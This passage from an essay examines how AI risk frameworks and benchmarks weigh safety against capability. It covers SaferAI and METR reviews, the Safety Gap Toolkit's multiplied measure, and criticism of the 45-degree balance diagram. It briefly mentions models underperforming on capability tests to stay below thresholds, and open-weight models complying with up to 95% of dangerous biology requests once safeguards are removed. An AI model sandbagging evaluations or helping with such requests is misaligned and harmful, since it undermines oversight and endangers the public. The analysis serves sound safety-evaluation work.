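Justifying the numbers is the hard part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, assesses the 12 policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper calls for each policy to pair an indicator of risk with an indicator of control, so that reaching a certain level of risk triggers a required level of control. Risk modelling should show that the pair keeps the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.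 Every company scored below 25% on defining that tolerance. Policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

Testing matters just as much, because a model that underperforms on the capability test could stay below a threshold it should have crossed. METR found that only 7 of the 12 policies included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. These counts date from 2025, and companies keep revising their policies. METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

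### Multiplying knowledge by willingness

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine a capability score and a safety-related score by multiplying them. They study open-weight models, which users can modify. Their measure of effective dangerous capability is

accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

A model that knows nothing dangerous, or never helps, should score close to zero. WMDP's multiple-choice questions measure the knowledge, and the option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. A refusal therefore doesn't lower the model's knowledge score, whereas it can when a tester marks refusals as wrong answers.

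Across Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% to 85%. With their safeguards in place, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the product of accuracy and compliance rate stayed below 0.05. Because refusal improved along with knowledge, the product was roughly constant as the models grew, except for one 70-billion-parameter model that complied more often. This is close to what a developer would need to achieve under the expected-harm model.

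After the researchers removed the safeguards, the models complied with up to 95% of requests and the product rose with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two products the safety gap. Unlike subtracting a safety score from a capability score, this subtraction is legitimate because it compares the same quantity for the same model, with and without safeguards. The gap shows that the larger models depended more on safeguards that people could remove. A good refusal score for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence about how much harm the model could do if misused.

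Ratios between these products are meaningful, however, only if an accuracy of zero means no knowledge, and a model that knows nothing can score about 25% on WMDP by guessing. Suppose the smallest and largest models, with accuracies of 55% and 85%, both complied with 95% of requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance would give 0.52 and 0.81, making the larger model about one and a half times as dangerous on this measure. Correcting for guessing lowers the accuracies to 40% and 80%, which would make the larger model twice as dangerous.

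Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their measure is "only a proxy". They test knowledge on harmless questions and willingness on harmful ones, so multiplying the two scores overestimates the danger if models answer the harmful questions less accurately. Even if both scores came from the same requests, the product could mislead. A model that knows the answers to half the requests and complies with half has a product of 0.25, but the share it both complies with and knows the answers to could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A direct test would ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues don't know of such a test, and note that publishing one could be a security risk.

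### The diagonal as a statement of priority

Defenders of balance can best reply that they never meant the diagonal as a measurement. Yang and colleagues called the AI-45° Law a guiding principle, and people often use "balance" this loosely. Someone who complains about their work–life balance means that one is getting too little attention, not that the two share a unit or should get equal time. Likewise, a developer could say that capability has had most of the money and talent, and that safety should now come first.

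That is reasonable, and none of the objections to P1, P2, P3 or P4 count against it. The expected-harm model supports part of it, since an AI model whose failures do more damage needs a lower failure rate. A rough rule can also be better than none while nobody has good estimates of harm.

But a statement of priority needs its own evidence, and a gap of 0.30 between two benchmark scores doesn't provide it. A developer also can't show that it has met the priority by plotting a model on the diagonal, as Shanghai AI Lab did with SafeWork-R1. The diagonal can also mislead developers about whether safety needs more attention. The developer of the second family of models would conclude that safety had received enough, even though expected harm had more than tripled. The developer of a harmless translation program would feel pressure to raise the program's safety score whenever its translations improved.

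In April 2026, Anthropic made a claim about priorities that avoids these problems. After judging that Mythos Preview's risk was higher than that of earlier models, it concluded that it would have to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations" to keep risks low. This is a claim that safety work is going too slowly for the capability that is coming. It could be wrong, but outsiders can challenge it by examining the threats, the monitoring and the model's behaviour, without deciding how many points of safety equal a point of capability.
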